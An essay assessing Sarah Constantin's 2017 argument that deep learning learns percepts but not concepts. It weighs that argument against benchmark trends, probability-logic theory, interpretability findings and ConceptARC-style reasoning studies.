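# Sarah Constantin's "Strong AI Isn't Here Yet" and whether deep learning forms concepts

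## What Constantin claimed about deep learning in 2017

In "Strong AI Isn't Here Yet", an essay published on her blog on 21 February 2017, the mathematician Sarah Constantin argued that deep learning recognised patterns but did not form concepts. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, was behind most of the celebrated advances in artificial intelligence of the preceding five years. Constantin disagreed with well-informed people she had heard predict that bigger and better systems of the same kind would soon reach strong AI, meaning machine cognition at or above the human level across tasks rather than in just one. She doubted that more computing power would enable deep learning to form concepts. She later withdrew much of this scepticism, and in *Rethinking AI* she wrote that the industry would probably create fully intelligent minds eventually.

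Constantin earned a doctorate in mathematics from Yale in 2015, specialising in applied harmonic analysis, a field that breaks signals and images into simpler components. According to her own biography, she worked in data science and machine learning at Palantir, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Starsky Robotics, and founded Daphnia Labs to speed up drug discovery with automation and machine learning.

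### Neural networks and what they could do

A neural network consists of nodes joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A node multiplies each value it receives from earlier nodes by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights and f is the fixed function. In a network that labels photographs, the first nodes receive the brightness of the pixels and the last ones give a score to each possible label. Designs differ a good deal, but Constantin pointed out that they all follow this basic format.

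Training is a search for good weights. The programmer chooses a measure of error, E, and runs examples through the network. Gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The new w is the old w minus η × ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the errors become small. The *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* on the blog Cold Takes contrasts this with fitting a straight line to data, where a formula gives the best two numbers directly. A deep network has no such formula, and the resulting weights may not mean anything to the people who trained it.

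By 2016 deep learning had an impressive record. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed it with technical advisers. In the ImageNet contest, a program offers five labels for a photograph and errs if the right one is not among them. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) reports that the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, transcription error fell from about 24% to 16% during 2011, when deep networks came into use, and to about 8% by 2015. A system from the laboratory DeepMind learned to play many Atari video games at a roughly human level without special tuning for each. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the top-tier professional Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March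 2016.

### The claim and its limits

Constantin claimed that if strong AI arrives within a reasonably short time, which she put at less than a hundred years "or something like that", it will be because of a conceptual breakthrough. She thought that scaling up existing deep learning algorithms and modifying them step by step would not be enough. She gave no probability that strong AI would arrive in that period, so an early arrival would refute her only if it happened without a conceptual breakthrough.

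A good deal therefore hangs on what counts as a new idea, and Constantin supplied a yardstick. Her major advances were neural networks themselves (1957) and backpropagation, the efficient way of calculating how much each weight contributes to the error. She dated backpropagation to 1986 and then, in a correction, to Paul Werbos's thesis of 1974. Her minor advances were three types of network:

- LSTMs (1997), which can carry information across long sequences such as sentences
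- convolutional networks (1998), which apply the same small filters all over an image
- neural Turing machines (2016, by her dating), which add an external memory that the network can read and write

Constantin's standard for a "breakthrough" is somewhat imprecise, because she offered both groups as examples. One new architecture about as important as the LSTM would confirm her claim on a loose reading, but a strict reading would require something comparable to backpropagation. She mentioned people who expected strong AI without even minor advances, and she called that "very unlikely".

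She did not claim that strong AI is impossible in principle or that nobody would build it, and she summarized her position as "I don't think we're done." Researchers were already trying conceptually new approaches, such as program induction, in which a machine infers a program from examples, and she thought these might lead to machines that learn concepts. She also thought narrow AI, which is competent at single tasks, might still matter enormously for the economy and culture. She did not mean to belittle people who work on deep learning, a field she admired and was trying to learn herself.

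### The survey of performance trends

On 28 January, three and a half weeks before the essay, Constantin published a survey called "Performance Trends in AI". She examined whether deep learning had raised performance above the trend set by earlier methods, and her findings varied by field.

| Field | Measure | Deep learning against the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | No gain; the best engines did without it |
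| Go | Elo rating | Stronger play, with far more hardware and data |
| Atari games | Score relative to a human tester | No earlier record for comparison |
| Image recognition | Accuracy | Clear jump in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | Clear jump in 2011 |
| Translation | Word overlap with a reference; human ratings | Unclear |
| Analogies, question answering, paraphrase | Accuracy | No clear gain |

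The Elo rating used for chess and Go is a logarithmic scale. The odds that player A beats player B are 10 to the power (E_A − E_B)/400, so a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Chess engines had gained Elo points at a steady rate for years, apart from a jump in 2008 that Constantin attributed to hardware. Giraffe, a deep learning engine from 2015, was rated only 2412, about the level of chess engines in the late 1990s. In Go, AlphaGo's Elo rating grew roughly linearly, or less, as its hardware grew exponentially. Constantin concluded that in games, deep learning is mainly a way to turn cheaper computing into better play.

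Constantin was too pessimistic about speech recognition, at least on the benchmark she cited. She wrote that machines were "still far away from human accuracy" and gave Microsoft's error rate on Switchboard as 6.3%. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.2%. In a later paper, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), the same team reported that its newest system got 5.8% of the words wrong, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. The team measured the human error rate by adding the test recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly workload without comment.

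An IBM group disputed the claim of parity in March 2017. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) argued that expert transcribers make fewer errors when asked for high-quality work. IBM measured a human error rate of 5.1%, using transcribers who listened more often and heard each remark in context. By August, Microsoft had matched that rate as well, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017). So when Constantin wrote, the gap between humans and machines on Switchboard was between zero and 0.7 percentage points. Miles Brundage, a researcher who published forecasts of AI progress, had given a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) marked that forecast false because, outside the benchmark, machines still failed with noisy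 rooms, strong accents and several speakers at once.

Her doubts about translation have held up less well. BLEU, the standard automatic score, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference. Constantin compared the scores of Google's new neural system (0.404 for English to French, 0.263 for English to German) with Arabic-to-English scores from contests in 2008 (0.48) and 2012 (about 0.4), and saw no improvement. But this comparison can show very little, because the language pairs and test sets differ. She acknowledged that BLEU might be a poor measure of quality, and noted that human judges had rated Google's neural translations 60–87% better.

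For Chinese to English, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives average ratings of 3.694 for the old phrase-based system, 4.263 for the neural one and 4.636 for human translators. The neural system had therefore closed 60% of the gap between the old system and humans, which is a large step. Independent evaluations also favored neural systems. Klubička and Toral (2017) note in *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* that human evaluators in the main translation contest of 2016 rated neural systems significantly above phrase-based ones in eight of nine language directions. In their own evaluation, they counted 54% fewer errors in the neural output.

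The other language tasks supported her argument better. Programs answered the analogy questions of the SAT, an American college admission test, about as well as the average applicant, and none of the programs on her list used deep learning. Researchers began using neural networks for question answering in 2014, without a large improvement over the best models of 2013. The best result in recognising paraphrases came from an older statistical technique. Constantin guessed that deep learning might suit sights and sounds better than symbols, and wondered whether people do things with concepts and principles that the algorithms of the time could not.

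Others pointed out a mistake in her treatment of images. In the survey, she wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down because accuracy on ImageNet was levelling off. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off however fast the programs improve. Cutting a program's error from 10% to 1% raises its accuracy by nine percentage points, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% raises it by only 0.9, though both are tenfold improvements. On 20 February Constantin redrew the graphs using the negative logarithm of the error rate, which shows those two improvements as equal steps. All six image benchmarks she plotted rose over time, except possibly the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the ImageNet line looked straight.

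She took this to mean that returns to added computing power were holding steady, which is slightly imprecise. If computing power grows exponentially while the log of the error falls in a straight line, each *doubling* of hardware cuts the error by the same proportion, but each added processor helps less than the one before. This doesn't undermine her practical conclusion that doing the same thing with more resources should keep improving narrow AI, "at least for a while". She published that conclusion one day before the essay, so her case against scaling did not depend on more resources ceasing to improve narrow AI.

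### What the curves could show about generality

Every line on these graphs tracks performance at one task, or one family of tasks. This is true even of the Atari scores, which summarise dozens of games. As Brundage explained, researchers copied one untrained design and trained each copy separately on its own game. A rising median score is therefore good evidence that the *method* is general, but it doesn't show whether a system that has mastered one game can use what it learned in another. Constantin quoted Brundage making this distinction, and he named transfer learning, the reuse of skills across tasks, as an area that had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. In January 2017 Brundage gave a 70% chance of an impressive transfer learning result within the year. He later scored the forecast as false, on expert advice.

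The curves also make it hard to tell gains due to better ideas from gains due to better hardware, a distinction on which Constantin's claim depends. The best median Atari score of 2017 was 434% of the human tester's, from a system that used a great deal of computing. Among systems with resources comparable to those of 2016, the best score that Brundage knew of was 223%. Constantin considered the jumps in image and speech recognition the most suggestive evidence in favour of deep learning, but there too she could not tell how much of the improvement came from more processing power.

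She looked for data on how well systems generalise from one domain to another and found none. She concluded that recent progress gave no reason to suspect that deep learning was already general-purpose. That is fair, but her survey had no measure of generality, so it could hardly have produced such a reason. She recognised that the question was perhaps "more theoretical", and her February essay gives a theoretical argument.

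### The expectation that scaling might suffice

By late 2016 people working on AI safety used the name "prosaic AGI" for a general system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Constantin rejected this possibility. The argument for taking it seriously was largely historical. Over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how to think.

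Karnofsky held a milder version. He wrote about "transformative AI", AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and put the chance of it within twenty years at 10% or more. He gave expert surveys little weight because he suspected that respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on an exercise in which his advisers and a few other young researchers listed the kinds of reasoning that machines could not yet reproduce. The list did not seem especially long to him, and he thought that many items might share a solution and many might be solved by improving deep learning further. He acknowledged that this evidence was weak, since the three main advisers were friends of his, early in their careers, and not a representative sample.

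The two positions are fairly close. Karnofsky thought that deep learning plus "perhaps a small number (1-3)" of comparable breakthroughs might be enough, and strong AI that arrived this way would be consistent with Constantin's claim. He also reported that symbolic and logical reasoning had proved hard to integrate into deep learning systems, which is close to her own complaint. Transformative AI is also a lower bar than strong AI, since a system could transform the economy while lacking many human abilities. They disagreed about whether deep learning could be enough without further breakthroughs, which he left open and she thought improbable.

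Karnofsky and Constantin both compared AI with biology, but drew opposite lessons. Karnofsky observed that a project such as growing meat from stem cells has hard steps that can be named in advance and faces slow experiments and regulators, but that nothing on his advisers' list clearly called for decades of trial and error. Constantin had seen larger drug-screening programmes and more molecular knowledge fail to produce more successful drugs. She thought getting AI "by accident" from very large networks was about as likely as getting a cure for cancer by accident from large amounts of genetic and molecular data.

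Image recognition fits that analogy poorly because, by her own corrected graphs, more computing had brought steady progress there. She attributed the success in vision to researchers' understanding of images. They knew that natural images are mostly smooth, so patterns at several scales can describe them efficiently. Convolutional networks do roughly this, and their design also borrows from the visual cortex. She suspected that training a machine to learn concepts would require a similar understanding of how concepts work, and she wrote that she no longer knew what concepts were.

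## Percepts, concepts and the argument from logic

Constantin used the word *percept* for a cluster of data points that are similar by some measure, such as photographs whose pixels nearly match a stick figure. A *concept*, in her usage, is a kind of object that stays the same when the raw data describing it change form. Her example was "man". She thought that machine learning had percepts only, and her reasons came from logic and probability theory. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

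1. People reason with general claims, such as "all men are mortal", and apply them to new cases.
2. General claims need predicate logic, which has "for all" and "there exists". Propositional logic has only "and", "or" and "not", so it can state that Socrates is mortal and that Plato is mortal, but not that all men are.
3. A machine that learns from uncertain data must give "all men are mortal" a probability, and for this it needs a stable set of things that count as men.
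4. Pixels supply only percepts, which do not give it a stable set.
5. A neural network is a restricted kind of probabilistic model.
6. Nobody knows how to handle general claims with Bayesian networks, a standard family of probabilistic models, so nobody knows how to do it with neural networks either.

She illustrated the problem with pixels by imagining a switch from 64×64 to 128×128 images. A 64×64 greyscale image is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a percept is a region of that space. A 128×128 image is a list of 16,384 numbers, so it cannot fall in the old region. The machine has to group its images of "men" again, and nothing guarantees that the new group will match the old one. A programmer could handle this change by shrinking the larger images, but only by telling the machine how the two formats correspond. It is much harder to say how a photograph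 of a man corresponds to a drawing of him or to his name.

### Chapman on relations, Russell on objects

Constantin took the point about logic from David Chapman, a former AI researcher. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his site Meaningness, Chapman argued that probability theory extends propositional logic to uncertain statements but cannot by itself express relations among several objects. "All men are mortal" is an easy case by his standards, because it concerns one object at a time. A statistician writes P(mortal | man), and readers understand that both words refer to the same creature. The trouble starts when one quantifier sits inside another, as in "every vertebrate has a father":

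∀x (vertebrate(x) → ∃y father(y, x))

Suppose a biologist also believes that no vertebrate has two fathers. A DNA test gives a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father and 0.99 that Harold is. How much should this lower the biologist's confidence in the general claim? Chapman wrote that logicians had worked out restricted systems for answering such questions, but no general one. Constantin's example is therefore weaker than the argument she borrowed.

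She quoted her other source, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on a different difficulty, which is that nobody tells a program which objects exist. Russell (2014), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, supposes that Bill is William's father and Bill is Junior's father, and asks how many children Bill has. In an ordinary database the answer is two, because different names are assumed to belong to different people and the list is assumed to be complete. Without those assumptions the answer could be one or any larger number, since William and Junior may be the same boy and Bill may have other children.

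Russell described this problem to introduce a partial solution. A programmer using the language BLOG specifies how many objects of each kind there might be, what properties they might have and how they produce data, and the software then infers the objects from the data. One application is seismic monitoring for the nuclear test ban treaty. Constantin called the inference of objects "a hard and unsolved conceptual problem". That is too strong for cases where somebody has already specified the kinds of object, but it is a fairer description of learning the kinds themselves, because the BLOG programmer has to supply categories such as "house" and "region".

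### After 999 mortal men

Constantin mentioned that someone who has seen 999 mortal men should expect the next one to be mortal too. Working this out separates the problem of assigning a probability to a general claim from the problem of finding the objects it is about. Let θ be the unknown rate at which men are mortal, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After 999 men, all mortal, the probability density of θ is 1000θ⁹⁹⁹. The next man is mortal with probability

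∫₀¹ θ × 1000θ⁹⁹⁹ dθ = 1000/1001,

and the next N men are all mortal with probability

∫₀¹ θᴺ × 1000θ⁹⁹⁹ dθ = 1000/(1000 + N).

This probability is one half for the next thousand men, about one in eight million for the next eight billion, and tends to zero as N grows. Someone who reasons this way is almost sure that the next man is mortal, but gives "all men are mortal" a probability of zero if there is no limit to the number of men.

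The prior is to blame. Spreading belief evenly over all the rates leaves nothing for the single rate θ = 1. Suppose instead that the universal law starts with a probability of 1/2 and only the other half is spread evenly. If the law is true, 999 mortal men in a row are certain. If it is false, they have a probability of ∫₀¹ θ⁹⁹⁹ dθ = 1/1000. By Bayes' rule the probability of the law rises to

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1000) = 1000/1001.

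So probability theory can handle "all men are mortal" if the law has a positive prior. But both calculations assume that someone has already counted 999 men. If two of the photographs show the same man, or one shows a statue, the count is wrong and the error can't be detected from the formulas. The difficulty in Constantin's example therefore lies much more in determining the set of men than in calculating the probability.

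### What logicians had already solved

Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) defined consistent probabilities for sentences of predicate logic half a century before Constantin wrote that it was "not necessarily known" how to do so. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, a later paper, explains that Gaifman's condition connects the probability of a quantified sentence to the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions. In the calculation above, for example, the probability of "all men are mortal" is the limit, as N grows, of the probability that the next N men are mortal. That limit is zero with the even prior and 1000/1001 with the mixed one.

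Choosing and computing these probabilities remained hard. Russell notes that specifying a single probability model by Gaifman's method requires a probability for every possible particular statement, plus constraints for infinitely many quantified ones. Speranski (2024) reports that no algorithm can decide which statements of quantified probability logic are true of all probability spaces, even if only finite spaces are considered.

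Constantin's account of logical induction needs a similar correction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and profit without limit. The paper's algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a limited stake and a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing time can make unlimited profits.

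Constantin described the algorithm as one for propositional logic and treated predicate logic as the unsolved part. The framework is formally propositional, as she said, but the units it combines include whole quantified sentences. If the axioms of predicate logic are among the premises, the prices converge to a coherent probability distribution over all completions of the theory, so quantified sentences also get coherent probabilities, though only in the limit.

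The paper also contains a result that supports her case, which she did not mention. It seems reasonable to require that belief in a universal claim approach certainty as the confirmed instances approach all instances. The mixed prior does this for mortality, since observing n mortal men raises the probability of the law to (n + 1)/(n + 2). But Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can do this for universal claims in general and also be coherent in the limit. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also deals with uncertainty about logic and mathematics, so it would not help with recognizing men in photographs.

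### From Bayesian networks to neural networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them and a table of probabilities for each variable. In an example that Russell takes from Judea Pearl, a burglary has a probability of 0.003 and an earthquake 0.002, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if both occur. The probability of all three is 0.003 × 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0000054. The list of variables is fixed, so ten houses need ten alarm variables, and the network cannot express a rule about all houses. Descriptions without such general rules can be very long. Russell estimates that the rules of chess take about one page in predicate logic and 100,000 pages in propositional logic.

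Constantin connected the two kinds of network through the weights. If each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, training becomes a Bayesian update of beliefs about the weights, and ordinary gradient descent is a search for the most probable ones. This is a reasonable way to view a neural network, but it does not establish her conclusion, because the distribution is over weights rather than claims about men, and it puts little restriction on what the trained network can compute.

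The more serious gap is that Constantin's premise was only that nobody knows how to make a Bayesian network represent general claims. If no such network could represent them, a restricted version could not either. But a network might still learn to do this without anyone knowing how, because training regularly finds weights that nobody would have known how to write down. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, could not have specified by hand how it should judge a Go position.

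Constantin recognised this objection. She wrote that believers in existing methods must expect networks to work out how to represent objects "under the hood", and she imagined a robot that learns about chairs, tables and falling objects just by navigating a room. She was sceptical, mostly because brute-force search had produced disappointing results in drug discovery. One reason for such results is multiple testing. If a laboratory screens 10,000 useless compounds and accepts a 5% false-positive rate, about 500 will look effective by chance.

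Large neural networks run a similar risk, since they have enough weights to fit accidental patterns. But researchers can test a trained network on thousands of new examples in minutes, whereas a compound may need years of trials. The analogy is therefore a good reason to distrust unchecked patterns, but only weak evidence that training cannot find concepts.

Peter McCluskey, a blogger who had experimented with neural networks in the early 1990s, took the opposite view the same month. He was responding to an argument he had heard in conversation that deep learning cannot be close to general intelligence because philosophers have failed for centuries to explain concepts. McCluskey thought that the behaviour of neural networks reflects how humans implement concepts. A network's criterion for "chair" may be a weighted sum with a thousand terms. People reject this as an explanation because they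 want one that uses ordinary language, avoids arbitrary-looking numbers and fits into working memory, but there may be no such explanation. He was "fairly confident" that concepts were not a major obstacle, but thought combining them as flexibly as humans do was probably still a hard problem.

McCluskey and Constantin both relied on general impressions, but some experiments were available. DCGAN, a network from 2015, generates pictures from lists of numbers. Its designers averaged the lists that produced faces with glasses, subtracted the average for faces without, and added the difference to the list for another face, which then appeared with glasses. In April 2017 OpenAI reported that a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Neither network was trained to detect glasses or favourable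 reviews, so Constantin's argument should have made both results surprising. They only partly test her criterion, though, because the raw data did not change form in either case.

### Features shared across languages and images

Researchers have since run that test on language models. In 2024 a team at Anthropic searched the model Claude 3 Sonnet for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable subjects. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the team had used only text to find the features. An English sentence, a Japanese sentence and a photograph have almost nothing in common as raw data, so by Constantin's definition this feature is much closer to a concept than to a percept.

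In 2025, Anthropic found evidence that a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, actually uses such features. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same features for "small" and for "opposite" in all three languages, along with others specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym instead.

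This is strong evidence against the claim that networks learn only percepts, but weaker evidence about general reasoning. A stable feature for one bridge does not show that the model can reason reliably about all bridges, and the features researchers can identify account for only part of what happens inside a model.

### ConceptARC

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied whether models use the right abstractions to solve new problems, using puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) organises such puzzles around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and has 480 test grids. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans,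 GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between humans and GPT-4.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models. They presented each puzzle both as an image and as text with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The table gives the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

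| Solver | Text | Image | Image, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Humans | – | 73.0 | – |

The drop from text to images overstates how badly the models fail Constantin's criterion. The team also asked each model to state its rule in words. With images and tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Models often misread the size of the grid, so they sometimes found the right rule but could not carry it out.

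With text, the scores instead overstated how often the models found the intended rule. One puzzle calls for removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit that encoded their colour, and remove the first two. This fits the examples, but it would stop working if someone renumbered the colours. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for humans. The human figure is less certain, because the team could not classify about 19% of the human rules.

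An unintended rule is not necessarily a percept, though. Mitchell's group asked whether models reason with human abstractions, while Constantin asked only that the abstractions be stable. A rule about connected patches of colour may be unlike human thinking and still work under any encoding of the grid. In *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, Mitchell concludes that whatever internal models these systems have "are not like ours". This could be true even if the systems have concepts in Constantin's sense.

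A smaller experiment by Beger and colleagues closely resembles her thought experiment about image sizes. They replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with ten symbols, such as "!" and "?", and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC collection, and from 23% to 15% on those of the harder ARC-AGI-2. A model that had learned only patterns of digits should have scored close to zero with the symbols, while one with fully stable concepts should have lost nothing. GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its score on the first set and two-thirds on the second. The team considers the study preliminary and attributes the loss to training on puzzles that use the usual digits.

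Two follow-ups in 2026 found that models apply rules less consistently than their scores suggest. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five further tasks for each puzzle:

- write a program for the rule
- tell valid examples from invalid ones
- produce a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work back from an output to a possible input

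On 400 public puzzles, the models got 63–89% of the ordinary test grids right, but passed all five further tasks on only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%. Requiring all five is somewhat harsh. Someone with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time, and the study has no human scores on these tasks. I find another result more convincing. When the team tried ten fresh sets of tasks for each of 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything, the model failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

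In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. They tested only open-weight models, so the strongest proprietary systems might do considerably better.

They also compared Qwen's internal representations of pairs of puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, with those of pairs that do not. Pairs that shared an operation were closer together up to 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This figure fell only to 71.6% when the team compared puzzles that looked alike, so visual similarity explains little of the grouping. Grouping by the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", was weaker, at 64.5%. Qwen therefore seems to have fairly stable abstractions, but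 they correspond more closely to operations than to the concepts the puzzles were designed to test. Mondorf and colleagues have not established that the model uses these abstractions to solve the puzzles. They suggest altering the representations to see whether its answers change, much as Anthropic did with opposites and synonyms.

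## Deliberate thought and the comparison with Gary Marcus

A system could have stable concepts and still be unable to reason with them. Constantin considered this possibility in *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, an October 2017 essay she labelled speculative. She had long felt that machine learning, though powerful, did not address some functions of the human mind, and she wanted to distinguish the kinds of thinking before defending that intuition. She guessed that neural networks do what people do in practised, effortless activity. She thought deliberate thinking was probably the hard part, and that nobody understood it very well.

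### Effort, explicitness and awareness

Constantin took her first distinction from the psychologist William James, who separated passive attention from voluntary attention. A fluent speaker notices a grammatical error automatically, while a beginner has to look for it. In one experiment, people who were making an effort to count passes in a basketball game failed to notice a gorilla on the court, though noticing it would have been effortless. A person can be very focused without trying hard, like a pianist playing a familiar piece. James thought that nobody sustains voluntary attention for more than a few seconds, and that people who seem to are repeatedly bringing their minds back to the topic.

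The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose commentary on Heidegger inspired much of the essay, emphasised how little of life requires such effort. People type without thinking about the keyboard unless they are learning or something breaks. Constantin agreed that most activity is like this. Because neural networks excelled at recognising patterns and learning movements, which people do without effort, she guessed that the networks were generally in the effortless state.

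Her second distinction was between explicit and implicit knowledge. Dreyfus believed nobody could write down rules that explain how a person drives a car, even with unlimited information about the brain. Constantin compared this with machine learning models whose behaviour has no explanation simpler than the model itself. She thought much of human cognition, including vision, might be impossible to simplify in the same way, so she did not object to neural networks merely because they were opaque.

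The third distinction was between awareness and its absence. Some blind people can guess where an object is much better than chance while sincerely denying that they see anything, which is called blindsight. Constantin speculated that awareness might depend on the brain labelling some signals as its own. When people move their eyes, for example, the brain predicts how their view will change, which keeps the world looking still. She was "pretty sure" that existing systems did not separate experiences inside awareness from those outside it, and were in effect always operating on blindsight.

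Constantin then argued that, in humans, awareness seems necessary for effortful attention, which usually accompanies systematic thought. Since machine learning systems are not aware, she saw reason to doubt that they will be good at reasoning. She admitted that she did not know whether these conditions hold in principle or only in practice. This weakens the argument a great deal, because machines may not need everything that human reasoning depends on. For example, people need sleep to reason well, but it doesn't follow that a program does.

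Blindsight is also an awkward example for Constantin. A cue makes guesses by people with blindsight more accurate, which she took to mean that attention can occur without awareness. She could reply that a cue attracts attention automatically and that effortful attention still requires awareness, but the essay offers little evidence for that beyond how effort feels.

### The evidence from hard-to-read fonts

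Constantin had what seemed to be more evidence for the link between effort and reasoning. Psychologists had reported that "disfluency", the experience of finding something hard to process, makes people think more carefully. She wrote that it improves syllogistic reasoning, scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and results on high-school tests. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball costs x dollars, x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10 gives x = 0.05.

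The finding about this test had already failed to replicate two years before she wrote. In the original 2007 experiment, 40 Princeton students averaged 2.45 correct answers with a hard-to-read font and 1.90 with a normal one. In *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. Across 7,367 people, the averages were 1.42 with the hard font and 1.43 with the normal one, and only the original experiment showed a significant benefit. That benefit came from a single problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it.

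The other findings also replicated poorly. The replication project Many Labs 2 tested the syllogisms in 2018 and found a standardised difference of −0.03, compared with 0.64 originally, according to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. As for schools, Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported in 2011 that students remembered material better in awkward typefaces, but *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* calls the later evidence inconsistent. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a meta-analysis of 25 articles that found no effect on recall (−0.01).

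Constantin was one of many to cite the original paper. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, counted 1,442 citations of it, compared with 349 and 139 for two papers that failed to replicate its findings.

The fonts may never have made people think harder, so these failures do not show that effort is useless. The hard font slowed people down only from 50 to 53 seconds, and Meyer and colleagues found little sign that people used the extra time to reason. Another result from the same paper supports Constantin's distinction better. In two of the experiments, participants learned afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and could try again. Those who then got all three problems right had averaged about 2.45 before the warning, so on average they had missed about half a problem that they were able to solve. Thinking again seems to help, although the warning also ruled out one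 answer to each problem.

### Equal behaviour and unseen cases

One reader told Constantin that the intricacies of human thought were irrelevant, because if two systems give the same output for every input, it doesn't matter how they work inside. The reader added that infinitely many procedures compute any given function, since you can always add a number and subtract it again, and could not think of any major success in machine learning that came from copying the human algorithm.

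The objection is correct that "strong AI" refers to what a system can do. But Constantin was using the process to predict behaviour not yet observed. No test covers every input, and two systems that agree on every tested input may disagree on others. Another reader similarly argued that an algorithm that closely resembles the human one is likely to be similarly general.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had produced a very clear example of such disagreement in 1997. As he recounts in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018), he trained small neural networks to return whatever number he gave them, f(x) = x. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. The networks then handled new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for instance.

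The network fails on odd numbers because of how it is trained. Gradient descent changes each weight by −η × δ × x, where η is the step size, δ is the error signal at the receiving node and x is the incoming value. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so during training the last input is always x = 0 and its weights never change. The last output node learns to stay at 0. Given 15, or 1111, the network returns 1110, which is 14. On a test using only even numbers, this network would give the same results as one that had learned to copy.

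The network's error is defensible, because the examples fit "copy everything except the last digit, and write 0 there" just as well as "copy everything". Preferring the second rule requires a bias towards rules that treat all positions alike. Marcus had argued since the late 1990s that people have such a bias because they perform operations over variables, as in algebra, where x can stand for anything. For example, anyone told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can immediately work out whether they have one. Marcus also reported that seven-month-old infants pick up abstract patterns from two minutes of examples.

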